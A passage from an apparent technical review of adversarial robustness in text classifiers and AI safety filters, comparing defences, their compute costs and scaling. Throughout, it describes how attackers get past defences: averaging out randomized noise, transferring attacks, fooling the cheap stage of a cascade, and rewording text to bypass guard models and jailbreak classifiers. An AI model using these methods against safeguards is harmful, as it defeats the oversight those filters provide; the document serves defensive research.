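PURE's fast decomposition also uses random numbers, and the exact version was less accurate under attack. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% with the random decomposition, 24.5% with the exact one and 6.3% with no defence. On MRPC, the corresponding figures were 17.2%, 3.9% and 2.3%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a quarter of PURE's gain on SST-2 and nine tenths of it on MRPC.

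Wang and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable output makes attacks harder to construct. If that is the full explanation, much of the gain on MRPC may come from the same kind of obstruction that AdvFooler provides. I don't think their results establish this, because the exact version's clean accuracy on MRPC was also 6 points lower, and noise that only confuses an attacker shouldn't improve accuracy on unaltered texts. The exact version may just have trained badly.

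An easy test would be to fix the finished PURE model's random numbers, so that the same text always gets the same answer, and attack it again. If accuracy under attack stayed at 17%, the randomness would have helped during training by making the model more robust, whereas a fall to 4% would mean that it had only confused the attacker.

### Attackers who average, and attackers who don't ask

An attacker who knows about AdvFooler can send every query several times and average the answers. In the example with two words, 25 repeats reduce the random error in each confidence from 0.05 to 0.01, and the chance of ranking the words wrongly falls from 29% to 0.2%. Ranking the words of a 44-word news item would then take 1,125 queries instead of 45. The extra queries would hinder the attacker, especially if the service limits queries, but would hardly prevent the attack. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge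 that averaging would roughly recover the original importance scores, but they don't test it.

An attacker who has a copy of a voting model can switch the copy to averaging, attack it, and submit the resulting texts to the real model. The two versions share a network and would usually agree on a label, so I expect many of these texts to fool the real model too. Li and colleagues don't report this test.

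An attacker can also avoid running the search on the target. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prepares altered texts on four other classifiers and sends the target at most ten candidates per text. One target was SHIELD, which replaces BERT's last layer with several small networks and mixes them at random. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Target | AG News | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
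| Undefended BERT | 58.8% | 99.1% |
| SHIELD | 47.1% | 97.9% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 33.3% | 85.4% |

SHIELD gave almost no protection on IMDB. Adversarial training did better on both datasets, although an attack success rate of 85.4% is still a poor result for a defence. In the same paper, TextFooler was limited to 100 queries, fewer than it needs to rank the words of an average IMDB review. It succeeded on only 4.1% of IMDB reviews against SHIELD, but even against the undefended model it succeeded on only 7.1%.

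None of these papers includes a transferred attack on AdvFooler, SAFER or PURE. Such an attack would probably succeed against AdvFooler, at least. AdvFooler's noise has to be small enough to leave nearly all labels on ordinary texts unchanged, so a text that fools the plain model by a wide margin should usually fool the noisy one too.

### Which methods survive the comparison

A method is worth considering unless another is at least as good on training time, prediction time and robustness, and better on at least one of them. With the corrected gains on MRPC, four methods meet this criterion: Flooding-X, TAVAT, FreeLB and PURE. DNE narrowly fails it because PURE gains 0.2 points more robustness and predicts almost three times as fast. DNE also lost 11 points of clean accuracy, compared with 2 for PURE.

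I would not put much weight on Flooding-X's place in that list. Wang and colleagues report average attack success rates for six datasets, and Flooding-X beats adversarial label smoothing only on MRPC, by a tenth of a point. FreeLB's place is no more certain, since PGD and TAVAT both did better than FreeLB on the other five datasets. PURE's result is more convincing because it had the lowest average success rate on all six, but it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain if the random numbers were fixed.

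TTSO++ has a much higher reported score than PURE, but I would not yet call it the better defence, because Wang and Lin list no recalibration step. They report 42.5% for TTSO++ under TextFooler on MRPC, compared with PURE's 17.2%. TTSO++ takes 1.1 times the ordinary training time and adds no work at prediction. The two papers give identical scores for the undefended BERT, so the comparison otherwise looks fair.

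The most important omission from the 2025 timings by Wang and colleagues is FreeLB++, which won the 2021 benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran PGD and FreeLB with five steps and trained for four epochs, so their table probably understates what adversarial training can do with more computation. FreeLB++ may have been surpassed by FAT, a single-step method from 2025. FAT reached 62.3% under TextFooler on AG News with 60 forward–backward pairs per text, as many as FreeLB++ uses in two epochs. The undefended models in the two papers scored within 2 points of each other, so a real advantage for FAT is plausible, but I know of no direct comparison.

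These results are all for BERT, and the ranking may not hold for other models. In Wang and Lin's tests, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 2 to 9 points on four datasets. For RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the same datasets, the change ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of almost 5. Raina and colleagues likewise found little benefit for DeBERTa on film-review sentences, where FreeLB scored 19.5%, ASCC 15.1% and the undefended model 17.8%.

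Two of the negative results are better supported. In the PURE paper, InfoBERT took longest to train and did worse than TAVAT on all six datasets. In the 2021 benchmark, it was level with TAVAT under TextFooler on AG News and 9 points behind on IMDB. SAFER with averaging did worse than FreeLB++ under all three attacks on both of the benchmark's datasets. It also used 16 to 100 times as many passes per prediction, so an operator who doesn't need a certificate has little reason to choose it.

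## How the cost of defence changes with model size

Most of the models in these comparisons have fewer than half a billion parameters. A model a hundred times the size of BERT needs about a hundred times the computation for every forward pass, with or without a defence. The computation needed for the defence may grow faster or slower than that, depending on how much adversarial training a larger model needs to become as robust as a smaller one.

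In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built classifiers from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Pythia is a family of open models that were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as spotting spam, rating IMDB reviews, or checking whether two passwords match.

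These attacks add a short string of tokens to the text, usually at the end, rather than replacing words. For example, one e-mail about a failed download ends with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The strongest attack, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens. In each iteration it uses the gradient to find promising changes to single tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, and RandomToken repeatedly tries strings of ten random tokens.

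### Size with and without adversarial training

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On IMDB, ten iterations of the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly every review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task where the model had to identify the longer of two words.

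Adversarial training worked at every model size. In each round, the program attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for all sizes. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved.

Nearly all the computation goes into the attacks. One GCG iteration takes a forward pass, a backward pass and 128 trial passes, which together equal about 131 forward passes. At eight iterations per text, attacking 200 texts takes about 210,000 forward passes, while training on 1,000 texts takes the equivalent of 3,000. The real gap is smaller because the added string comes last, so the program can reuse its computation for the text before it.

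Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but more computation in total.

### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues then plotted the compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts against the compute used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that an attacker can offset a doubling of adversarial training with less than double the compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who quadruples the training only forces the attacker to double their compute.

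The curves for larger models are more favourable to the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. This is an extrapolation, and the slope stayed below 1 even for the largest models they tested.

The slope also compares the computation for training, which the defender does once, with the computation for attacking a single text, which a spammer with 10,000 messages might have to repeat 10,000 times. GCG also requires the attacker to run a copy of the model, whereas an attacker who sends queries leaves that computation to the service. Belde and colleagues needed almost the same number of queries against Llama 3 as against the far smaller DistilBERT, so under that kind of attack a larger classifier mainly increases the service's own computation.

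*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Larger models took up to 20 times as much compute to break as smaller ones with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with another attack. Success rates were similar across model sizes.

### The exponent of 0.60

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published Pythia data to estimate how defence compute grows with model size. The analysis covers eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each on the spam task. For each run, Canale added up the computation for both attacks and training until the model met a stopping rule:

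- GCG, with 128 iterations, succeeds on at most 10% of texts;
- it still does so at the next checkpoint tested;
- accuracy on clean text is within 2 points of where it started.

All 16 runs got there, and the compute they needed grew as

defence compute ∝ (number of parameters)^0.60,

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs 10^0.60 ≈ 4 times the defence compute, or between 2.6 and 6 times at the ends of the interval. The largest model in the analysis has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest and needs about 33 times the compute.

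The computation needed for defence grows as model size to a power below 1 because larger models need fewer training examples. The number of examples needed was proportional to model size to the power −0.42. The computation per example is proportional to model size, so the total should grow with an exponent of about 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, which is close to the measured value.

Defending a larger model takes more computation in total, but less relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same data takes ten times as much computation for a model ten times as large. If the defence took ten times as much computation as fine-tuning for the small model, it would take only about four times as much as fine-tuning for the large one.

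| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for a model ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Longer word | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

Training against RandomToken instead of GCG gave no scaling exponent, because no model of any size reached the 10% target against GCG on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. More rounds of training against RandomToken may never be enough to reach the target, whatever the size of the model.

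The exponent of 0.60 may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest only 5, and made the training attacks stronger over the course of each run. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the compute they used and made compute seem to grow more slowly with model size. Canale points this out and also fitted the exponent to just the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds. The result was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low. There is also weak evidence, not statistically significant, that the exponent rises with model size. I would be wary of using 0.60 for a model of 70 billion parameters.

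### From added strings to synonyms

These exponents all come from attacks that add strings of tokens, so they apply to word substitution only by analogy. A model can learn to ignore gibberish at the end of an e-mail, but it can't ignore a substituted synonym in the same way, because the synonym is part of the message it has to classify.

The Pythia models' protection depended quite closely on where the attack string appeared. Training against GCG at the end of a text also protected models of every size against BEAST, which adds its string in the same place. When GCG put its string nine tenths of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the start, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. A synonym attack differs from the training attack more than a moved string does.

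Two studies test synonym attacks on models of different sizes, but neither measures how much training each size needs to reach a fixed level of robustness. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to choose synonyms that push the model towards a wrong label. The table gives the attack's success rate against the smallest and largest models in two families, T5 and OPT, without any defence.

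| Dataset | T5, 60 million → 11 billion | OPT, 125 million → 13 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 85% → 66% or 48% | 23% → 15% |
| SST-2 | 73% → 77% | 16% → 19% |
| MRPC | 96% → 92% | 22% → 12% |
| AG News | 58% → 15% | 26% → 18% |
| DBpedia, 14 topics | 60% → 11% | 28% → 20% |

(The paper prints two results for the largest T5 on IMDB. The 66% also appears as the score of Flan-T5, a version with extra training on instructions, so 48% is probably the right one.)

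Larger models usually resisted attacks better, especially T5 on the two topic tasks, but on SST-2 the largest model in each family did slightly worse than the smallest. Even where size helps, it adds a lot of computation to every prediction. The largest OPT model needs about 100 times as much as the smallest, and on IMDB this lowered the attack's success rate by 8 percentage points.

The low rates for OPT may also be due more to the attack than to the models. The same attack succeeded on only 13% of IMDB reviews against Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, while the plain search by Belde and colleagues succeeded on 98% against the later Llama 3. Llama is unlikely to have become that much more fragile between versions.

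The paper reports two ways to save memory with little effect on the success rate. Low-rank fine-tuning kept the rate within half a point of that under full fine-tuning on IMDB, and storing the parameters at four bits instead of sixteen changed it by less than a point.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler and A2T's attack on ten models that detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Averaging their results over the three tasks and both attacks gives attack success rates of 46% for BERT-base and 49% for BERT-large, 42% and 41% for the two sizes of RoBERTa, and 44% and 50% for the smallest and largest GPT-2. Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, had the highest average, at 56%. I see no sign in these results that larger models are safer against standard synonym attacks.

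The defence PURE helped Qwen2.5 less than it helped BERT, but the two models differ in type as well as size, so size alone may not explain the difference. Estimating a scaling exponent for word substitution would require an experiment like the Pythia one, with A2T or FAT in place of GCG.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so an operator can use more computation per text without changing the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation helps against attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI reasoning models since replaced by newer ones. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. In most such tests, the attack's success rate fell towards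 zero as the model reasoned longer, without adversarial training.

Forty human testers also needed more attempts to break the model at the highest reasoning level, averaging 22.6 per successful attack compared with 11.0 at the lowest.

Longer reasoning didn't help when the rule itself was vague. An automated attacker trying to get harmful information out of the model soon found wordings that arguably broke no rule, no matter how long the model reasoned. Moderation has many such borderline cases, whereas the topic of a news item is usually clear.

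In the test closest to classification, Zaremba and colleagues had a version of o1 name the object in images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the images fooled the model 46% of the time at first and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning.

McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. When they let an open reasoning model use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning on the same images, it gained little robustness. After they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, longer reasoning helped significantly. If the same holds for text, longer reasoning would add to adversarial training but couldn't replace it. Synonym substitution is a milder case, though, because a text with a few odd words is still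 readable.

Reasoning increases computation proportionally more for short texts. A token takes roughly the same amount of computation whether the model reads it or writes it. A 44-word news item is about 60 tokens, so 2,048 tokens of reasoning would make classifying it take about 35 times as much computation. A 208-word review would take about 8 times as much. Reasoning also increases the delay, because the model writes its tokens one after another.

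In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) confirmed that more inference-time compute made smaller open models, including Qwen3, more robust. However, they found that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust when the attacker could see it. The service should therefore keep the reasoning private and return only the label, although Wu and Xiang warn that some attacks can extract hidden reasoning.

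None of these papers tests a reasoning model on synonym substitutions in a text classifier.

### The comparison with images

Researchers have trained image classifiers against attacks for much longer, and there the returns on compute look poor. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the model size, the number of ascent steps, the length of training and the data. Among the best models at each level of compute, accuracy under attack grew as

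accuracy ∝ (training compute)^0.01.

This exponent describes how accuracy rises with compute, whereas Canale's describes how much more compute a larger model needs to reach a fixed target. Starting from 60%, ten times the compute would raise accuracy to about 61.4%, and a hundred times to 62.8%.

Details of the training mattered more than large increases in compute. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published model with a reported accuracy of 63.6% and got 59.9% with the same settings, a bigger difference than a hundredfold increase in compute would make on their own curve. Adding a million synthetic images also increased the improvement from extra compute. Scaling can still help when data and model grow together. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 project that trained a model with a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples and beat earlier results on ImageNet by more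 than 10 points.

Synonym substitutions resemble altered pixels more than added strings, because they change the content itself and can appear anywhere in the text. This suggests that the image results, which are more worrying, are the better guide. But word-substitution defences don't seem to have reached the same plateau. Tripling FAT's training epochs raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack on IMDB from 37.8% to 70.8%. If accuracy had scaled with the number of epochs to the power of 0.01, it would have risen only to 38.2%.

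## What deployed text safeguards spend on robustness

Platforms run text classifiers on posts and comments, mail providers and app stores use them to catch spam, phishing and scams, and AI companies use them to screen language models' inputs and outputs. Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published figures on how much computation such filters require. None of them gives a figure for defending against word substitutions, so that amount can only be inferred from the figures for screening at scale.

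### Gmail's spam filter

Spammers try to evade Gmail's filter with look-alike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing, according to Google (2023). Google responded with RETVec, a new component that turns words into numbers based on their characters and was trained on deliberately altered text. It raised the filter's spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4%, and cut the use of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, by 83%. TPU use fell because RETVec has only about 200,000 parameters and the transformer that processes its output could also be made smaller without losing accuracy.

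Synonyms are harder to handle than altered spellings. A character-based encoder can place "fo0lish" close to "foolish" because the spellings nearly match, but it can't use spelling to match "fraud" with "hoax".

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on computational overhead, for its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic fine-tuned these language models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using training examples generated from a written list of rules. They defend against jailbreaks, which are a different threat from word substitution.

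In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that their classifiers added 23.7% to computation. They applied a cost per token to a random sample of real queries and assumed efficient caching. The classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the guarded model refused about 19 more than the unguarded one, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic.

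The 23.7% is the compute added by having a guard rather than none, as a share of the compute used by the model it protects, so it can't be compared with a run-time multiplier such as RTD-Guard's 4.0.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the original Constitutional Classifiers system with three successors. One of these, the "exchange classifier", reads each answer together with its prompt, while the original used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

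| System | Computation (original = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The move to an exchange classifier comes closest to showing how much computation robustness requires. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation and had about half the rate of serious vulnerabilities. But only two such vulnerabilities were found, so the improvement could be chance. The final system had the lowest rate of all and used the least computation.

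Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the final system's compute overhead as roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, which takes more compute to run than 3.5 Sonnet, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. The table's drop from 100 to 3.5, a 29-fold saving, is a safer guide. The announcement also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from the table's 0.073%, the fall is about a third.

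### The cost of a cascade

Much of the saving comes from the cascade, in which a cheap check reads every text and an expensive one reads only the suspicious few. If the cheap check costs c1, the expensive one costs c2, and the cheap check passes on a share p of all texts, then

expected cost per text = c1 + p × c2.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) points out that cost and delay both rise linearly with the share of inputs passed on. The same is true of ProxC as more inputs fall back to a full certificate.

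Anthropic's two-stage cascade fits the formula well. Its first classifier uses about a third as much compute per input as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. With c2 = 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so any large further saving had to come from the first classifier.

They replaced it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. Because c1 is close to zero and 5.5% of traffic is passed on, p × c2 accounts for nearly all the remaining computation. An earlier post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that linear probes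 roughly matched a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a similar design for detecting prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They estimate that checking every request with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service. A probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, though the error bars were wide, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much. Since the probe itself costs almost nothing, this corresponds to sending about 2% of prompts to Flash.

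A filter for comments or e-mail usually can't use this method, because no large model is already reading the text, so its fast first check has to be a separate model. *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026), which concerns search advertising, gives realistic times: about 5 milliseconds for a classifier of roughly BERT's size and 200 for a language model with 8 billion parameters. If the small model sends 5% of texts to the large one, the average time per text is 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 15 milliseconds, compared with 200 if the large model reads everything.

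The saving depends on p staying low, but p can change. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that passes on texts whose score falls within a margin of the decision threshold. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 made little difference for most tasks. For toxic comments, where the threshold was unusually low, it sent most texts to the slowest stage and raised the average delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a cascade that saved money at launch can start losing money as its early stages settle fewer cases, and recommends continuous monitoring.

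### Getting past the cheap check

A harmful text that the cheap check clears never reaches the expensive one. The share of harmful texts caught is therefore

share the cheap check passes on × share of those that the expensive check catches.

If the first stage flags 95% of harmful texts and the large model catches 98% of those, the cascade catches 93%. If an attacker's word substitutions cut the first stage's rate to 20%, about the accuracy to which TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT on AG News, the cascade catches at most 20% of the altered texts, however good the large model is.

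Probes have a similar weakness. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42.5% of prompts written to evade detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Robustness therefore matters most in the lightweight check, where extra passes also add the most computation because they run on every text. The table continues the example, assuming that RTD-Guard quadruples the time this check takes and wrongly flags 10% of the texts that would otherwise have passed, which then go to the large model.

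| Arrangement | Calculation | Time per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large model reads everything | 200 | 200 ms |
| Plain cascade | 5 + 0.05 × 200 | 15 ms |
| Cascade with a lower threshold | 5 + 0.22 × 200 | 49 ms |
| Cascade with RTD-Guard | 4 × 5 + 0.145 × 200 | 49 ms |
| Cascade with 100 random copies | 100 × 5 + 0.05 × 200 | 510 ms |

Randomized smoothing makes no sense here, since running the large model on every text would take less than half the time. Adversarial training looks much better because it leaves the average time at 15 milliseconds, provided the trained model doesn't send more harmless texts to the large model.

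The comparison between RTD-Guard and a lower threshold is closer. For the same 49 milliseconds, the operator could drop the detector and have the large model read 22% of texts instead of 5%. Many altered texts are just across the boundary between labels, so a cascade that passes on uncertain texts would catch many of them, unless the attacker keeps substituting words until the first check gives a high-confidence label. Nobody seems to have tested the two against each other.

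An attacker can also increase the computation a safeguard uses. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), on adversarial attacks against cascades, measures the computation for a text as the sum over every stage it reaches. TextFooler makes an average of 317 queries per news item. If all of them reached the large model, one attempted attack would use 65 seconds of computing time, compared with about 5 seconds at the usual average time per query.

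### Moderation and guard models under rewording

*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) provides the most direct test, running standard word-substitution attacks against commercial and open guard models. Averaged across the guards, the TextFooler attack succeeded 46% of the time on one type of malicious prompt and 48% on another.

Other studies reword text without searching for the changes most likely to fool the classifier, so they measure its sensitivity to ordinary rewording. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) sent online comments to four commercial moderation services, one from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Clarifai. They then translated one sentence of each comment into German and back, or had GPT-3.5 rewrite the comment. The share of comments flagged changed by 1 to 6 percentage points after back-translation and by 5 to 32 after rewriting, depending on the service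 and dataset. Label changes in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, so more labels may have changed.

Some of the flips look like failures to recognize synonyms. All four services flagged "Are you really that ignorant?" but cleared "Are you truly that uninformed?" Other flips are defensible, because GPT-3.5 tends to make rude comments more polite when it rewrites them. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand and found that 35 were no longer harmful after rewriting, which is too few to explain the larger changes.

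The services' speed was largely unrelated to their stability. Clarifai's service took 717 seconds to process all the comments and was usually the least affected by rewriting, while OpenAI's took 15,480 seconds and was affected the most. Clarifai accepts larger batches, which probably explains much of its speed.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each answer. When a guard had confidently called the original answer unsafe, it called at least one paraphrase safe in 36% to 75% of cases, which is the kind of flip an attacker needs. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently called safe flipped to unsafe.

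I'd treat the 36% to 75% as rough.

The percentages appear to come from small samples, and the model that wrote the paraphrases also judged whether they kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters agreed with only 64% of its "same meaning" judgments, although stricter confidence filtering raised that figure.

Their remedy adds nothing at prediction. They fine-tuned each guard once, pulling its scores for all paraphrases of an answer towards a common target p̂ by minimising

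(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the safety score of paraphrase i. Using the plain average as the target made the guards more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores towards "safe". A target that usually leans towards the less safe scores worked better. Flips from confidently unsafe fell from about 50% to 10% for the larger guards and from 55% to 7% for the smaller ones, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of the six. Pinneri and Louizos did not test the result against a deliberate attack.

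Detectors can still miss an attack that their developers know about. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition for detectors of machine-written text, the two winning teams caught 97.7% of such texts overall. Synonym swaps were among the hardest changes to handle, with a detection rate of 61.3%, and stayed difficult even for teams with access to the code that made them.

Using a larger moderator does not guarantee robustness either. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), automated rewriting that kept the text readable got past Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest moderator in the main test, 73.0% of the time. Some proposed defences would also take a lot of computation to run on every post. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* uses a language model to write N rewordings of each text, then runs M detectors on all N + 1 versions. With three detectors and five rewordings, each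 post needs 18 detector passes, plus the much larger amount of computation required to write the rewordings.

### Attacks in the wild

Zhu and colleagues call word-level changes the primary practical threat to language systems, because spell-checkers catch typos and rewritten sentences seldom work or keep their meaning. Both reasons now look weak. Spammers used character tricks against Gmail enough that Google rebuilt part of its filter, and the rewriting in *EvoHarmBench* worked most of the time. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the filter that the streaming site Twitch uses on chat messages, tested robustness with altered spelling, spacing and punctuation rather than synonyms.

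People certainly reword posts to get them past filters, but it is much less clear whether anyone runs a program like TextFooler against a live service. Operators rarely publish attack rates of any kind, and they may not be able to tell from their own logs, because an altered text that gets through looks like any other harmless text. An operator could estimate how many get through by sending a random 1% of cleared texts to the large model, which in the example above would add about 2 milliseconds per text. On a platform with a million texts a day, if one in a thousand were an altered text that had slipped through, the sample would contain about ten of them. The large model would miss some, so the estimate would be low.

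The compute spent on robustness is just as hard to separate from the rest. Sharma and colleagues included paraphrased and translated examples in their classifiers' training data, so some of the training compute presumably went toward resisting rewording, but their 23.7% figure covers only the compute used to run the classifiers. Google's 83% saving combines the effects of a more robust encoder and a smaller network. To isolate the compute spent on robustness, an operator would have to build the same filter with and without the defence, run both on the same traffic, and publish how much compute each used.
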